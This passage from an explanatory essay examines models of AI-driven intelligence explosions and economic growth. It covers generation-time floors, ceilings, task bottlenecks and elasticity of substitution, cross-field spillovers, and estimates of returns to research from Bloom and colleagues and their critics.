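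Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), includes the cost of the machines. In the model, people spend a fixed sum each year on AI systems that do research alongside a constant number of humans. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and the rate of doubling rises in proportion to the size of the whole research community, human and AI. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the humans provide, the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half.

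Solomonoff thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years, although he called infinity "a bit high". He wrote that such infinities usually mean that the equations break down nearby. His most critical assumption, he wrote, was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that expecting more of them was a matter of faith.

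*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) showed that a singularity occurs even if computers' total power grows as the square of knowledge rather than exponentially, but not if it grows only in proportion to knowledge. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) narrowed the gap between these two cases. In Ord's stepwise terms, making the nth generation n log n times as fast as the first is not quite enough for a singularity, but making it n(log n)² times as fast is.

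### A floor under the generation time

Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. In AI, one turn of a loop takes anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Finding a better way to train the next model takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades.

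The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold may find some improvements, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside never changes. A loop that shortens training looks more promising, since each new model would arrive sooner than the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have explored this possibility, and Ord expects training time to eventually reach a minimum too. Ord's expectations are engineering judgements that can't be proved by the theorem, but a singularity would require turns shorter than a second, then shorter than a microsecond, and so on indefinitely.

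The table shows how a floor, or minimum turn length, affects growth in an invented example. Each turn raises A by 10 percent. The first turn takes a year, and each later turn takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Without a floor, infinitely many turns take exactly ten years in total. In the middle column, no turn can take less than a month. Each entry is the level of A after the last completed turn.

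| Years | Every turn takes a year | Turns shorten to one month | Turns shorten without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 23 | infinite |
| 12 | 3.1 | 229 | – |
| 15 | 4.2 | about 7,100 | – |

The loop's generation time reaches its floor after a little over nine years, when A has risen less than tenfold. Until then, A's annual growth rate climbs from 10 percent to more than 200 percent. After that the rate stops rising, and A roughly triples every year. The last two columns are identical at year nine, so nobody could tell from measurements of A up to that point whether a floor lay ahead. Measuring the generation time would at least show how close it was to any known minimum. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training.

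He expects an explosion to pass through similar phases, which he numbers from 0 to 3. In phase 0, human researchers drive steady exponential growth. In phase 1, the only super-exponential phase, AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed, so the growth rate rises. In phase 2, research is fully automated and the generation time has stopped falling, so growth is exponential again but at a much higher rate. In phase 3, A approaches a ceiling and growth slows until the curve is flat.

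This sequence depends on each turn multiplying A by the same factor, which Ord calls "quite plausible" but doesn't derive. If each turn adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the turns stop getting shorter. If the percentage gain per turn keeps rising, as it does when the returns to research effort stay above 1 and the loop supplies all of that effort, growth remains super-exponential even with a fixed generation time. The floor on generation time rules out a singularity in every case.

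### Ceilings

Phase 3 begins when something limits the level of A itself. The simplest equation for this adds a braking term to exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling. When A is at 1 percent of the ceiling, it grows at 99 percent of its original percentage rate. At half the ceiling it grows at 50 percent of that rate, and at 90 percent of the ceiling it grows at 10 percent of that rate. A therefore follows the S-shaped logistic curve. Ord applies the same idea to faster growth by subtracting a term that starts near zero and eventually cancels the progress.

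In the standard model of research, diminishing returns slow the growth of A but never stop it, whereas a ceiling would. This is because the model uses a power law, but a real loop could stop completely.

Ord lists limits that might stop growth, the highest of which is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, can't predict every chaotic system, and loses a game if its opponent starts with too great an advantage. A lower limit comes from resources. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. Sandberg notes that even at the speed of light, the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time, so anything that needs resources in proportion to its size must eventually grow more slowly than an exponential. Knowledge has no such obvious limit. By Sandberg's figures,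 physics allows a one-kilogram system one metre across to store about 10^43 bits.

Other limits apply only to particular ways of building AI. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may use its hardware inefficiently. Training data may lack information about some skills, especially those that people can't put into words. An explosion could also stall before reaching any of these limits, for example because a system became too complicated for its successors to improve. Explosions might therefore end at very different levels, and one could end without producing anything close to a perfect reasoner.

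In Burtsev's model, research gets harder without limit as A approaches a fixed ceiling, so any self-amplifying loop stops amplifying itself before A reaches the ceiling. A new type of chip or training method could raise the ceiling and start another episode. The height of the ceiling is also a poor guide to how fast A rises. In his illustrative scenarios, going from 50 to 80 percent of the same ceiling takes 72 years without feedback and less than half a year with the strongest feedback he tries. He chose those feedback strengths to show a range of outcomes rather than estimating them from data.

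### How a model that must fail can still be useful

Since some limit will eventually intervene, a model with a singularity in it is certain to be wrong at some point. It can still be accurate for most of the climb. Suppose A starts at 1, has a ceiling of 1 million, and follows

dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1,000,000)

Without the bracket, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. When A reaches 10,000, the bracket has reduced the growth rate by only 1 percent. By then A has doubled 13 times, and the ceiling is fewer than seven doublings away. A forecaster who left out the ceiling would be almost exactly right throughout this ten-thousandfold increase, but would then wrongly predict that A passes the ceiling and becomes infinite.

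Sandberg concludes that, in general, a model's fit to past and present growth should count for more than unrealistic behavior in its predictions of the future. But the fit can't be used to locate the ceiling, because at A = 100 the bracket changes the growth rate by one part in 10,000, far too little to detect in real measurements of technology. Estimates of the ceiling have to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of chips.

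### Explosive and merely fast

Sandberg complains that people dismiss the subject because the word "singularity" makes them assume it involves something infinite and therefore unphysical. The theorem gives them better grounds for rejecting the infinity, but growth can be very rapid without becoming infinite.

Having a singularity is a poor test of how much a loop matters. Ord compares two loops that show this, and we have worked out some numbers for them. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time grows without limit as turns are added, so this loop has no singularity. Yet if A starts at 1, it reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits. Those four turns take just over two units of time. In the second loop, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about 100 units of time,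 but it takes more than 12,000 turns to raise A by 10 and more than 10^43 turns to raise it by 100.

It makes more sense to ask how much A will rise before it reaches a limit, and how quickly it will rise compared with how quickly people can respond. Growth is explosive when its percentage rate keeps rising, but it can be fast without being explosive. Even a loop that can't sustain itself can grow fast. The one with a gain of 0.95 grew by 81 percent a year.

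In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought expects about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if AI never improves its own software. It argues that the resulting decisions would arrive much faster than human institutions are designed to handle, leaving little time for long deliberation or trial and error.

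Ord told Rob Wiblin (2026) that AI improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion but could still be dangerous. He imagines a feedback loop that only makes AI research ten times as fast. Each step takes a tenth as long and adds as much as before, so the curve keeps its shape. Every year would bring a decade of progress at the old human pace. If A would have doubled every year with people working alone, it would now grow 1,024-fold a year, which is still ordinary exponential growth. But safety research and society's ability to adapt might speed up much less.

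## Bottlenecks and loops that reinforce one another

The standard model of research has one level of technology and one supply of labour. Actual research consists of many different jobs, such as choosing a question, writing code, building equipment and running experiments, and a new tool rarely speeds up all of them. A loop that looks strong in the standard model can therefore stall because a single job stays slow. Progress in one technology also speeds up progress in others, so several loops can produce explosive growth together even if each would fade on its own.

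### Left and right shoes

A factory that makes a thousand times as many left shoes can't sell more pairs until it also makes more right shoes. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, because neither can replace the other. Two brands of petrol are close to perfect substitutes, because a driver with plenty of one doesn't need the other.

Most inputs lie somewhere in between. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs they use when the ratio of their prices changes by 1 percent. For shoes, σ is 0. If σ is 1 and one input gets cheaper, people buy just enough more of it to keep its share of their spending the same. If σ is below 1, its share falls, and more of the money goes to whatever is still scarce. If σ is above 1, its share rises, and people can eventually do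 without the other input.

Suppose AI makes 90 percent of research tasks a thousand times faster and leaves the other 10 percent as they were. Let x₁ be the amount of work that gets done on each of the fast tasks and x₂ the amount on each of the slow ones, both starting at 1. If all tasks have equal weight, the usual formula for total research output is

R = (0.9 x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.1 x₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

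The table shows the factor by which R rises, first if researchers stay on their current tasks, and then if they can move to wherever another hour of work helps most.

| σ | Nobody changes task | Researchers move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 61 |
| 1 | 501 | 501 |

The 9.9 in the top row can be checked with a project that used to take 100 hours, 90 of them spent on the tasks that are now fast. Those 90 hours shrink to about five minutes, but the other ten hours remain, so the whole project is about 9.9 times faster. Making the fast tasks infinitely fast would raise that only to 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

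Bottlenecks weaken a feedback loop by lowering f, the share of research work that the loop supplies. The condition f × r > 1 came from a formula with σ = 1, in which f stays constant however uneven progress becomes. If σ is 0.5 and nobody changes task, a 1 percent improvement in the fast tasks at first raises research output by 0.9 percent. Once those tasks have become ten times faster, the same improvement raises output by only 0.47 percent, and after a thousandfold speed-up by less than 0.01 percent. If returns to research effort, r, are 2, the loop gain f × r starts at 1.8 and has fallen below 1 by the time the fast tasks have sped up tenfold. A loop that meets the condition at first can therefore stop meeting it as its own progress lowers f.

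### Automating research task by task

In a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones examine what happens to long-run growth when machines take over research tasks. They treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, and they assume that a task needs either a machine or a person.

Suppose machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops. If σ is below 1, research gets a one-off boost, but its long-run growth rate usually stays the same, because human researchers are still the scarce input. If σ is exactly 1, the growth rate rises permanently. If σ is above 1, growth explodes under fairly general conditions, even without any automation, because a growing stock of equipment could replace the researchers entirely. Aghion and colleagues take this as one reason to think σ is below 1.

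Automation may also continue without ever finishing. Let machines take over a fixed fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year. With λ = 1 and σ below 1, knowledge eventually grows at the rate

g = (θ/(1−σ) + n)/β

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If σ is 0.5, β is 1, and machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, knowledge grows by 4 percent a year with no new researchers at all. The same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more attention. This looks like a self-sustaining loop, but the equation takes θ as given. If the improvements themselves don't keep automation going, θ is an outside input like any other.

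Once machines do every research task, human labor no longer limits research, and growth explodes if r exceeds 1, as in the standard model. If σ is below 1, automating most of the tasks does not have the same effect.

Even complete automation may not lead to an intelligence explosion. AI might cope with a stock of knowledge too large for any one person to learn, but if the easy ideas are gone, a better researcher, like a better fisherman, "would not change what is in the pond", as the chapter puts it. Physical laws may also limit how far some essential input can improve. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, but the efficiency of power plants rose only modestly and faces a thermodynamic limit.

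Incentives are also a bottleneck. Suppose each innovation needs a machine step followed by a human step, and each new product displaces the last. If AI makes the machine step almost instantaneous, an innovator has hardly any time to earn a profit before the next product arrives. Private firms then stop paying for the human step, and innovation tapers off. This objection applies to commercial research that still needs people, and much less to a laboratory that uses its own improvements internally.

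### How much weak links hold back the economy

Economists call a slow but essential task a weak link. One well-known model of weak links is named after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer inverts it immediately.

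The historical record fits this account. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Many inventions in that period also automated parts of research. But the theory predicts no explosion from partial automation, so we can't tell from the record what would happen if the remaining tasks were automated too. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

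To put numbers on the constraint, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while the amount of everything else stayed the same. Output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2 percent richer if σ is 0.5, and less than 1 percent richer if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would add 18 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that answer when σ is 0.2.

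These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that workers replaced by AI do no other work. If the cognitive workers all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same assumptions with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 18. Many would surely be less good at unfamiliar work, such as wiring a house, but some movement into these jobs is likely.

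Jones and Tonetti then let automation feed on itself. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They run this model with two sets of numbers:

- In the cautious version, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075.
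- In the fast version, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The model's measure of feedback, Φ, works like a loop gain, with a threshold of 1. Φ is 2.06 in the fast version of the model and 0.95 in the cautious one. At 0.95, the feedback multiplies the effect of population growth so much that the economy would eventually grow by 19 percent a year, but reaching that rate would take a very long time.

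Whether Φ falls above or below 1 in the cautious version is too sensitive to the inputs to rely on. By the rough formula that connects Φ to the data, raising σ alone from 0.3 to 0.4 takes Φ from 0.98 to 1.11. The estimates also rely on an automation history obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in which years, which the economists call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half as high, the lower bound on the 3.6-point gap drops to 0.1. The slow start is more robust than the threshold, because it comes from people still doing tasks that are essential to the rest of production.

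An intelligence explosion depends only on the tasks inside its own feedback loop. Running a kindergarten and sitting with a confused dementia patient at night may resist automation for decades. This work matters for GDP, but a chip designer doesn't need it done before starting on the next chip. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, cognitive ability explodes while output rises only modestly at first, because making goods still takes physical work. Output could follow later if the new intelligence found ways to speed up innovation in physical tasks.

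### Two fields that help each other

Bottlenecks arise because research needs many inputs. But if several of those inputs are improving, they can speed up one another's progress. Better chips run better design software, which in turn leads to better chips. Economists call these effects spillovers, meaning that progress in one field makes research in the other more productive.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a model around a whole network of such fields. The smallest network has two. Let A₁ and A₂ be their levels of technology, with a fixed number of researchers in each:

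dA₁/dt = k₁ A₁^(1−β₁) A₂^φ₁

dA₂/dt = k₂ A₂^(1−β₂) A₁^φ₂

As before, β₁ and β₂ measure how quickly ideas get harder to find within each field. The new exponent φ₁ is the percentage by which research in field 1 speeds up when field 2 improves by 1 percent, and φ₂ is the percentage by which research in field 2 speeds up when field 1 improves by 1 percent.

Dividing each equation by its own A gives growth rates of k₁A₂^φ₁/A₁^β₁ and k₂A₁^φ₂/A₂^β₂. For field 1 to keep a constant growth rate, its partner's help must exactly cancel its own rising difficulty, so β₁g₁ = φ₁g₂. For field 2, β₂g₂ = φ₂g₁. Multiplying these together gives β₁β₂ = φ₁φ₂. If the spillovers are any stronger, so that

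β₁ × β₂ < φ₁ × φ₂

both growth rates eventually rise, and the pair explodes.

Suppose β is 1 in both fields, so that neither could keep up its growth rate alone. If both spillovers are 1.1 and the fields start at the same level, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If both are 0.9, each doubling takes about 7 percent more. A strong spillover can make up for a weak one, so spillovers of 4 and 0.3 still pass the test because their product is 1.2. But help in only one direction never passes, however strong it is. If chips help biology enormously and biology does nothing for chips, the product is zero, and biology's growth depends on the chip industry's.

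In a larger network, progress can return to its starting point by many routes, for example from chips to software to materials and back to chips. A square table called a matrix can account for all of them by recording the percentage by which each field eventually rises when another rises by 1 percent. Applying the matrix to a small percentage gain in every field gives the gains that follow, and applying it to those gives the next round. After many rounds, the gains usually settle into fixed proportions, and each round then multiplies them all by the same number, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If this eigenvalue is above 1, the network explodes, even when no field could do so alone. For two fields, it is the square root of φ₁φ₂/(β₁β₂), so this condition matches the product test.

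### When output pays for research

The other channel in Davidson and colleagues' model is an economic loop in which higher output finances further research.

For most of history, extra output fed extra people, and some of them had ideas that raised output further. In rich countries today, higher incomes generally go with smaller families, which breaks this loop. A rich country can spend more on its scientists and draw people into research from other work, but its wealth doesn't produce more people. Anybody with money can build more machines, though. If machines do the work that people used to do, extra output buys extra labour again, in the time it takes to build a factory or a data centre rather than the 20 years it takes a child to grow up.

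The economic loop can transform growth with little contribution from research. In their review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, robustly and substantially raises growth. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. This nearly reverses the usual story, in which machines first improve themselves and the economy follows.

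How the two channels combine is clearest in an example that Aghion and colleagues work out for σ = 1. Let machines do a share f of research and a share a of ordinary production, and let output rise in proportion to technology. Growth then explodes if

f × r/(1 − a) > 1

The numerator is the loop gain. The denominator appears because part of any extra output goes into more machines, which produce more output to reinvest. With half of production automated, this reinvestment doubles the effect of the research loop. So an explosion needs full automation when σ is below 1, but can happen well short of it when σ is 1. Trammell found and repaired an error in the last step of the published proof, and the result still holds.

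### How much automation would be enough?

Multiplying the last condition through by 1 − a turns it into f × r + a > 1. The economic loop is simply one more term in a sum. With software research, hardware research and all other research as separate fields, the condition becomes

f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_O r_O + f_Y > 1

Each f is the share of the work that machines do in software research (S), hardware research (H), other research (O) and the production of goods and services (Y). Each r is the return to research effort in that field. The terms are added together because every loop runs through the same pool of machine labour, which grows if software gets more efficient, if a dollar buys a faster chip, or if there are more dollars to spend. A 1 percent larger pool raises software research effort by f_S percent and eventually improves software by f_S × r_S percent, which directly enlarges the pool.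 Hardware research works the same way, while other research raises output, which can be spent on more machines.

This agrees with the product test for two fields. If machines do a share f of the research on both software and hardware, and λ is 1, each field gives the other a spillover of f. Each field's own progress also helps it by f, which reduces its drag to β − f. As long as neither field can explode alone, the pair explodes under the product test if f² > (β_S − f)(β_H − f), which rearranges to f/β_S + f/β_H > 1.

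The table gives an example with returns of 5 in hardware research, about what economists have inferred from the history of computer chips, and round figures of 1 in software and 0.5 in all other research. It shows what share of the work machines must do before growth explodes, assuming that share is the same throughout.

| Machines do a share f of | Sum of the terms | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
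| Software research only | 1 × f | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 × f | 17% |
| All research and all production | 7.5 × f | 13% |

The last three thresholds are 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7.5. All three depend mostly on the returns in hardware. If those were 2 instead of 5, the threshold for automating everything would rise from 13 percent to 22. Setting the returns in other research to zero would raise it only from 13 percent to 14.

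Low thresholds like these are suspect because machines already do far more than 13 percent of what people did in 1900, yet growth has stayed near 2 percent. The calculation assumes σ = 1, which means that abundant machine labour can always make up for a shortage of people. If σ is below 1, f shrinks as machine labour becomes plentiful, and a network that starts above the threshold may soon drop below it.

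A network just past its threshold may also accelerate very slowly. In the power-law equation, an exponent of 1.1 with initial growth of 2 percent a year puts the singularity 500 years away. The same arithmetic gives about 23 years for the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model, but their full simulation takes about 40 years to get there because the last weak links disappear slowly.

### Software research with a little help

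In their main simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate software research completely and other sectors by only 5 percent. When they calibrate the model to trends in AI progress, it reaches a singularity within six years.

The round figures from the last table show how a little automation outside software research could matter so much. Fully automated software research contributes 1 × 1, which is exactly the threshold. Five percent automation elsewhere adds 0.25 through hardware, 0.025 through other research and 0.05 through production, for a total of 1.325. These small additions make the difference only because the software loop is already near the threshold. If returns in software research were 0.6, the total would be 0.925 and growth wouldn't explode. In this simplified sum, software returns need to be at least 0.675 to reach the threshold.

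The simulation starts with software research already automated, so the six years are counted from that point and don't predict when automation will happen. The singularity also assumes feedback with no minimum delay, so growth in a real loop would stay finite, though it could still be enormous within six years.

In a column called *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same researchers connect the laboratory to the wider economy. They argue that if AI systems become abundant and firms deploy them everywhere, they may boost technology outside AI as well as the production of goods. Their case therefore depends on AI being general. If a system were excellent at writing training code but could do nothing else, the small additions would be zero.

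### The race between bottlenecks and automation

Davidson and colleagues find that even when tasks are complements, their result still holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links. The two papers differ mainly on how long that will take.

How much bottlenecks limit research depends on how many tasks remain slow. Suppose machines' output is effectively infinite at every research task except a share m, and all the researchers have moved to those remaining tasks. Research output then rises by a factor of (1/m)^(1/(1−σ)). With σ at 0.3, that is 27 when a tenth of the tasks remain, about 720 when a hundredth remain, and over 19,000 when a thousandth remain. If nobody can move, the factors are only 2.7, 7.2 and 19. Much therefore depends on whether the researchers whom AI frees from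 coding can help with the tasks that are still slow. They may be able to design better experiments, but they can't substitute for the chips that some experiments need.

If automation stalls with a hundredth of the tasks left, research effort hits a ceiling and there is no lasting explosion, but 720 times as much research is still a large increase. If automation continues, the speed at which m shrinks matters more than σ. When m falls by 10 percent a year, research output grows by about 14 percent a year at σ = 0.3, and still by 10 percent if tasks can't substitute for one another at all. Growth accelerates only if the percentage rate at which m falls increases.

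Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives roughly this reply to Jones. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer consist of human labour, so the key event is the arrival of general-purpose robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In the version Jones presented in 2026, his fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent. The post reaches its date by extending a pattern so far seen mainly in cognitive tasks to physical work, and most of its argument depends on that extension. But it makes the good point that tasks that resist automation slow an expansion only if the expansion needs them.

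*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously they take weak links. National income statistics are unlikely to show soon which camp is right. In the cautious version of Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that never automates the last 3 percent of tasks follow indistinguishable paths for the next 75 years. Spending within research should be more informative. If AI makes some research tasks nearly free and laboratories then spend a growing share of their budgets on the tasks it can't do, bottlenecks are outweighing the feedback loops.

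## How to estimate a loop's strength from data

Steady or even accelerating progress in a field does not show that the field sustains itself, because its workforce and funding may have been growing too, as they were in Kurzweil's example of computers.

Ideally, we would test a loop's strength by freezing every outside input at today's level and seeing whether the growth rate fell. This frozen-inputs test is rarely possible because successful fields attract staff. Economists instead compare how fast a field's inputs and outputs grew, and use a model to estimate what a fixed staff would have achieved.

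### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. The number of effective researchers is calculated as research spending divided by wages, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra effort. If a fixed staff could keep up steady percentage growth, research productivity would stay constant. Instead, it was falling in all the areas studied, which were computer chips, crop yields, medical research and the American economy as a whole.

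The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. That rate held between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. A researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971.

In the standard model with λ = 1, research productivity falls by β percent each time A rises by 1 percent. An 18-fold fall over 43 years is about 6.7 percent a year. Dividing that by A's growth rate of 35 percent a year gives a β of roughly 0.2, so r is about 5.

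For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure A by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used. Research productivity on this measure fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, or about 5.1 percent a year, while TFP grew by about 1.65 percent a year. That gives a β of about 3.1 and an r of about 0.3. To keep growth constant, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years.

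Both cases fail the frozen-inputs test, because β is above zero in both. If the chip industry had kept its 1971 research staff until 2014, the model implies that annual growth would have fallen from 35 percent to about 9 percent, and chips would have improved about a thousandfold instead of three millionfold. If the American research force had stayed fixed for the same length of time, TFP growth would have fallen from 1.65 percent to about 0.5 percent, and TFP would have risen by 45 percent instead of doubling.

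The growth rate drops by a similar factor in the two cases, although r is about 16 times higher for chips. This is because the drop depends on how fast the inputs were growing before the freeze. The returns to effort instead measure how strong the loop would be if the technology could supply its own researchers. The growth rate takes about 15 years to halve in the chip case and about 20 for the economy, so we would learn very little from a few years of flat budgets.

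### Why chip progress did not run away

Although an r of 5 is far above the threshold of 1 and engineers use chips to design chips, people did most of the research. If computers had done 5 percent of it, the loop gain would have been 0.25, enough to make long-run growth about a quarter faster than without them. For chip progress to accelerate by itself, computers would have had to do more than a fifth of the research.

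The percentage rate held steady at 35 percent, which is evidence that the gain was below 1. With a gain above 1 and a growing research force, it should have climbed.

However, any help from computers also means that 5 is too high an estimate of r. The count of inputs includes only people, so the design software's contribution is wrongly attributed to them. If computers did 10 percent of the research throughout, the earlier equation for steady growth with a partial loop gives an r of about 3.6 and a gain of 0.36.

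### Criticisms and replies

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) first object that Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose by a factor of 64,197 rather than falling by a factor of 18, because the yearly gain in transistors per chip was 1,155,546 times larger in 2014 than in 1971.

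Both figures follow from the same β. When β is about 0.2, each researcher's percentage contribution falls as A^-0.2 while the absolute contribution grows as A^0.8. A researcher in 2014 therefore added far more transistors than one in 1971, but a much smaller percentage. Only the percentage matters for the frozen-inputs test. Guzey and colleagues accept this, writing that the form of an idea is irrelevant if the question is whether a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. Their objection counts more against the paper's title than against using the paper here.

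They also point out that Bloom and colleagues measure progress inconsistently. Because life expectancy has risen roughly linearly, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved for medicine instead of percentage growth. Choosing the measure to fit the historical trend guarantees that the yearly output of ideas is roughly constant, so estimated research productivity depends only on the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues reply that if even linear growth takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be harder still. That is right, but the medical figures are still hard to compare with those for chips.

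The count of chip researchers is a more serious problem. Guzey and colleagues show that four adjustments could eliminate the 18-fold rise. The first, which drops research outside semiconductors, comes from Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count. The other three are assumptions. Half of the remaining semiconductor work may now go into products such as solar cells and sensors. The best people may have left for software, so the average researcher has a quarter as many ideas. And the firms may have become so old and bureaucratic that every improvement takes twice as many people. The table shows how each adjustment changes the estimates, again with λ = 1.

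| Adjustments made | Research effort in 2014 (1971 = 1) | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| Drop research outside semiconductors | 8 | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| Also drop work on other semiconductor products | 4 | 0.09 | 10.8 |
| Also allow for lost talent | 1 | 0 | no limit |
| Also allow for ageing firms | 0.5 | −0.05 | not defined |

In the last row, chips would have improved at an ever faster percentage rate with a fixed research staff. Guzey and colleagues don't believe this and offer the exercise to show how easily the estimate changes. Bloom and colleagues ask in reply whether anyone thinks the effective, quality-adjusted number of chip researchers was the same in 1975 and 2005. Few people would, but an r of 7 or even 10 is harder to dismiss. All these adjustments weaken the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, and so make a closed chip loop look stronger, which doesn't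 support doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible.

The estimate for the whole economy relies on worse data. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was 5 percent lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled. TFP changes with recessions and badly used resources as well as with inventions, and it hardly reflects free services such as Wikipedia. If TFP understates the growth of technology, the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of r is too low. But r would reach 1 only if technology had grown about three times as fast as TFP, or around 5 percent a year, for most of a century. That would be a very large error, but TFP is unreliable enough that we can't rule it out.

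Later work partly supports each side. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews evidence from Bloom and colleagues and from other papers, and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and found the same pattern.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separate the step from research to patents from the step from patents to growth. Using 45 years of data on the patents of all American firms, they find that patents per unit of research input have been rising. Firms that increase their patenting still raise their labour productivity by a fairly steady amount, but the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder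 to sell rather than harder to find.

If this is right, the β of 3.1 reflects both the difficulty of research and unrelated factors that slow growth. A loop inside research would avoid some of those factors, since a better design tool helps the next designer whether or not it raises the firm's sales. But patent counts are a questionable measure of invention, because a change in patent law can raise them without anyone inventing more.

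### What goes wrong in the estimation

Researchers who agree on the data can still get r wrong in several ways. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey the methods in *Estimating Idea Production*. What they call the "naive" approach divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input, and they consider it good only for rough estimates.

The naive ratio can't separate λ from β. For example, r is 5 whether λ is 1 and β is 0.2 or λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The two versions predict the same history as long as research effort grows steadily, but different futures if the technology takes over all of its own research. Each doubling of A would then take 57 percent as long as the one before in the first version and 76 percent as long in the second. Telling the versions apart requires a period in which research effort suddenly jumped or collapsed while little else changed. Erdil and colleagues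 cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, which suggests that λ is well below 1.

The ratio also assumes that output has had time to adjust to the growth of inputs. In a hypothetical field, λ and β are both 1, so r is 1, and staff and technology have both been growing by 2 percent a year. Staff growth then jumps to 20 percent, and over the next five years technology grows by an average of only about 3.2 percent a year. Dividing 3.2 by 20 gives an estimate for r of 0.16 instead of 1, and the estimate would take decades to approach the true value. This example assumes that research produces results immediately, and if results take several years to appear, the estimate is lower still.

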